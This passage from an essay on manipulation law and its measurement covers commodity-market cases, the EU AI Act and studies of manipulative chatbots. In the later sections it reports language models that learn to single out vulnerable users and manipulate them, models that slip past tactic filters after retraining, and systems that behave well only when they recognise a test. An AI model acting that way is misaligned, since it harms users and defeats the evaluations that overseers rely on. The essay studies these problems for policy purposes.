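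Sunstein's approach also limits the overbreadth he warns about, but it does so by not covering most disputes. Misleading a customer into enrolling is an egregious case, and a pale grey link probably isn't. Either someone must still draft a narrower rule for the link, or courts must extend the right case by case, leaving firms unsure for some years what the law requires.

### Artificial prices

Financial markets provide a longer record of rules with and without intent. Under the traditional American test for manipulating the price of a commodity or a futures contract, the authorities must prove four things:

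- the accused could influence market prices;
- an artificial price existed;
- the accused caused it; and
- the accused specifically intended to cause it.

An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. The test therefore has an external condition that is hard to establish as well as an internal one.

In *CFTC v. Wilson*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued over bids made by DRW, a trading firm run by Donald Wilson. In 2011 DRW placed more than a thousand bids for an interest-rate future just as the exchange was working out the contract's daily settlement price. Hardly anyone else was trading the contract, so the bids raised the settlement price, which made a large position DRW already held more valuable. Everyone could see the bids, their effect and DRW's gain.

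Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW in 2018. He found that DRW believed the contract was worth more than other traders had realised, and was willing to trade at the prices it bid. The agency had not shown that those prices were artificial, or that DRW had meant to make them so. Sullivan rejected the agency's argument, in effect, that a price becomes artificial when somebody bids in order to move it, because this would merge two of the four requirements. Someone can want to affect a price without wanting to make it false, just as someone can want a reader to stay without wanting her to stay by mistake.

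The EU's Market Abuse Regulation does not generally require intent. A trade or an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price level. Traders have a defence if they prove that they acted for legitimate reasons and followed a practice the national regulator accepts. Their reasons therefore still matter, but they have to prove them, much as the recipient of a suspicious gift has to explain it under the doctrine of undue influence.

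DRW would not necessarily have lost in Europe. If its bids were genuine and close to what the contract was worth, they gave no false signal, and the price was not artificial. Without an intent requirement, the agency would not have had to prove intent, but it would still have had to say what the price would have been in a properly working market. A consumer agency has the same difficulty when it has to say how readers would have decided on a fair cancellation page.

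Both systems combine several kinds of rule. Since 2011 the American agency has also had an anti-fraud rule that covers reckless conduct and doesn't require proof of an artificial price. EU law requires most member states to treat serious market manipulation as a crime when it is intentional. Under the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934, if a company's director buys and sells its shares within six months, the company can recover the profit whether or not the director used inside information. This rule catches some innocent directors, but they lose only their profit and can avoid the risk by waiting longer between trades. Most people accept this more readily than they would accept prison for the same directors.

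### Labelling tactics

Developers of language models cannot wait for courts to decide what counts as manipulation, so researchers have built tests. One type checks only whether the text contains certain tactics. *DarkBench*, by Esben Kran and colleagues (2025), used 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of undesirable behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and trying to keep the user talking. The researchers ran the prompts on 14 models and had other language models label the replies. These judges found at least one of the behaviours in 48% of cases on average, and in 30% to 61% of cases depending on the model.

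The test is inexpensive and repeatable, and it can reveal differences between developers. But its prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so the 48% figure does not measure the rate of manipulation in ordinary use. The categories are also broader than manipulation. One is producing harmful content on request, which may be dangerous without manipulating the person who asked for it.

The dataset *ChatbotManip*, by Jack Contro and colleagues (2025), comes close to the experiment of assigning aims to web designers. The researchers told a chatbot to manipulate a simulated user, to persuade the user, or just to be helpful, and human annotators read the conversations. The annotators saw manipulation in about 84% of the conversations in which the chatbot had been told to manipulate. Chatbots told only to persuade also often used tactics such as stirring up fear. If the instruction determines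 whether a conversation is manipulative, the annotators missed about one manipulative conversation in six, though in some of these the model may have failed to follow its instructions. If manipulation does not depend on the instruction, the conversations in which chatbots stirred up fear to persuade were not false positives.

Annotators also disagree. For the dataset *MentalManip* (2024), Yuxin Wang and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 4,000 film dialogues contained manipulation. All three agreed on 2,915 of them, or 73%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was about 0.6, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable for language research but too low for imposing a fine, particularly as manipulation by film characters tends to be more obvious than manipulation on cancellation pages. A model that closely imitates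 such annotators will either reproduce their disagreements or give a single confident label that obscures them.

### Measuring effects

The other type of test has people interact with the system. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three chatbots. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering people towards an option that was worse for them, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants discussed invented financial decisions, such as which product to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict.

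| Chatbot | Moved towards harmful option, financial | Moved towards harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics made no noticeable difference. A test for those specific tactics might have rated the third chatbot worse than the second, although they were about equally harmful. The neutral row also matters, because more than a third of people moved towards the worse financial option without being steered. But the groups were small, the decisions had no real consequences, and the researchers had decided in advance which option was harmful, a judgement somebody would have to defend outside the laboratory.

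A much larger study at Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues (2026), points to the same conclusion. It had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. When instructed to manipulate, the model could change what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it succeeded. Results also varied by subject and country, so passing a test in one setting does not show that a model would pass in another.

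This makes labels a poor substitute for measuring effects, but they may still be useful. A guilt trip that fails is still an attempt, and on Noggle's account an attempt is enough to count as acting manipulatively. The two types of test seem to measure different things, what the system does and what happens to people, rather than the same thing with different accuracy.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) used both in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They collected 1,200 farewells to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and found that the apps answered 37% of them with an emotional tactic such as guilt (43% in an earlier version of the paper). In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. This last finding is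 the most useful, because people who stay to enjoy themselves and people who stay to complain look identical in a count of messages, but only the second group gives much reason to think something has gone wrong.

### Innocent influences and missed ones

These methods make different errors. A rule based on effects will catch accidents, such as UPC's wrong date. Under a strict version of the AI Act, it might also catch every serious factual mistake by a chatbot. The European Commission tries to prevent this by suggesting that a system which incidentally produces false information may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it away from sensitive uses such as health and elections. This spares honest developers, but it requires examining again what they did and could have foreseen.

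The harm requirement has the opposite effect. Even if the news site used an AI system to run its six screens, a reader who paid for four unwanted months would lose only $40. The number of people affected can count towards significance, but the guidelines also require a material effect on individuals in every case. So a system could take small sums from a million people without breaching Article 5(1)(a), although it might still break consumer law. Under the guidelines, the ban also does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. Philosophers who think Irving manipulated Tonya for her own good would say the chatbot manipulates its users for theirs, but the Act is not meant to prohibit it.

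Averages can also hide manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else.

This would be hard to detect. Suppose 10% of people accept a neutral offer, and a targeting system persuades the 2% who are vulnerable to accept while making everyone else the neutral offer. Overall acceptance rises to 11.8%. If a tester compares two groups of 1,000 people, the expected difference is 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the tester could easily attribute it to chance and pass a system that had manipulated every vulnerable person. Looking separately at people who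 are lonely, ill or in debt would help if the tester guesses correctly who is vulnerable.

### Learning to pass

An influencer who knows the test can also prepare for it, most simply by adding a disclosure. The European Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation partly by transparency, and encourages providers to explain how their systems work. A firm could respond by adding a line such as "This assistant may suggest reasons to stay" and changing nothing else. Warning people about a default removed less than half of its effect on their choices of medical treatment, so the firm might keep most of its extra subscribers and gain a defence. Krook cites growing evidence that people trust a chatbot more when a label tells them it is an AI, so the notice could even help the firm.

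Developers can do the same to a list of tactics, without necessarily intending to. Suppose that 15% of readers stay after talking to a plain assistant and 40% after talking to one that the news site has trained to keep them. A published test flags 60% of the second assistant's messages. The site trains it again, penalising flagged messages, until the test flags only 5%, and 38% of readers still stay. Retraining has removed most of the flags, but the assistant's lead over the plain one has only fallen from 25 percentage points to 23. Something like this happened in the work by Williams and colleagues, where using other language models to filter out bad replies during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

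Testers could keep some of their questions secret. Regulators have less freedom to do this, because people are entitled to know what the law forbids, and Noggle's complaint about rules that people cannot tell they are breaking applies to secret rules. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard ("readers who have decided to leave must be able to") but keep the tasks and the choice of test subjects secret. Unannounced measurements of effects on real users are harder to prepare for than a check against a list of forbidden phrases. They would also help with systems that behave well only when they recognise a test, a risk that the European Commission mentions in its discussion of deceptive techniques.

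Firms can also game tests based on effects. If a regulator limits the share of readers who give up while trying to cancel, a firm can make it harder to start cancelling, so that only the most determined readers reach the page where the regulator begins counting. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count from the moment a reader decides to leave, but no website records that moment.

### Correcting first and punishing later

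Many of these difficulties seem less serious if an agency can order redesigns and refunds based on bad effects alone, but must show intent, or at least knowledge, before it can punish anyone. If the agency then mistakes an accident for manipulation, it does little injustice.

Existing law sometimes separates correction from punishment, so that intent or knowledge affects only the punishment. In California, an agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent, whatever the business intended, but the maximum fine per violation rises from $2,500 to $7,500 (before adjustment for inflation) if the violation was intentional. The EU's market rules require intent only for criminal liability. In the case against Amazon, a violation did not require knowledge, but a civil penalty did.

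The AI Act separates the two only partly. A provider who breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, even if no one acted deliberately. Whether the infringement was intentional or negligent is one factor in setting the amount, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This may be fair to the careful provider who makes a mistake. A less obvious drawback is that the European Commission gives the size of the fines as a reason for reading the ban narrowly. Authorities would have less reason to be cautious about what the ban covers if orders to withdraw or change a system came under a different article from the Act's largest fines.

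Correction alone would not deter many firms. The news site earned $6,400 from its six screens. If agencies catch one such site in four, and a site that is caught only has to repay the money, it can expect to lose $1,600 and keep $4,800. A rational publisher would therefore leave the screens in place until it was caught. Correction also costs innocent firms money, and a small publisher with two merged billing systems may find a redesign more expensive than a modest fine.

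The best answer to the problem of deterrence is that a correction order changes what the firm knows. Before the order, a manager could say she had no idea readers were giving up at the fifth screen. Afterwards she has the agency's figures, and if the screens are still there six months later, or have come back in another form, she can hardly claim an oversight. The agency still would not know what she originally intended, but it would have enough to justify a penalty for what she did after the order. California's rule about businesses that know of a harmful interface and do not fix it relies on the same reasoning. Firms that change their design every few months would remain a problem, since they could claim ignorance about each new page. For them, an agency may need either a record of earlier orders or a fine for failing to test.
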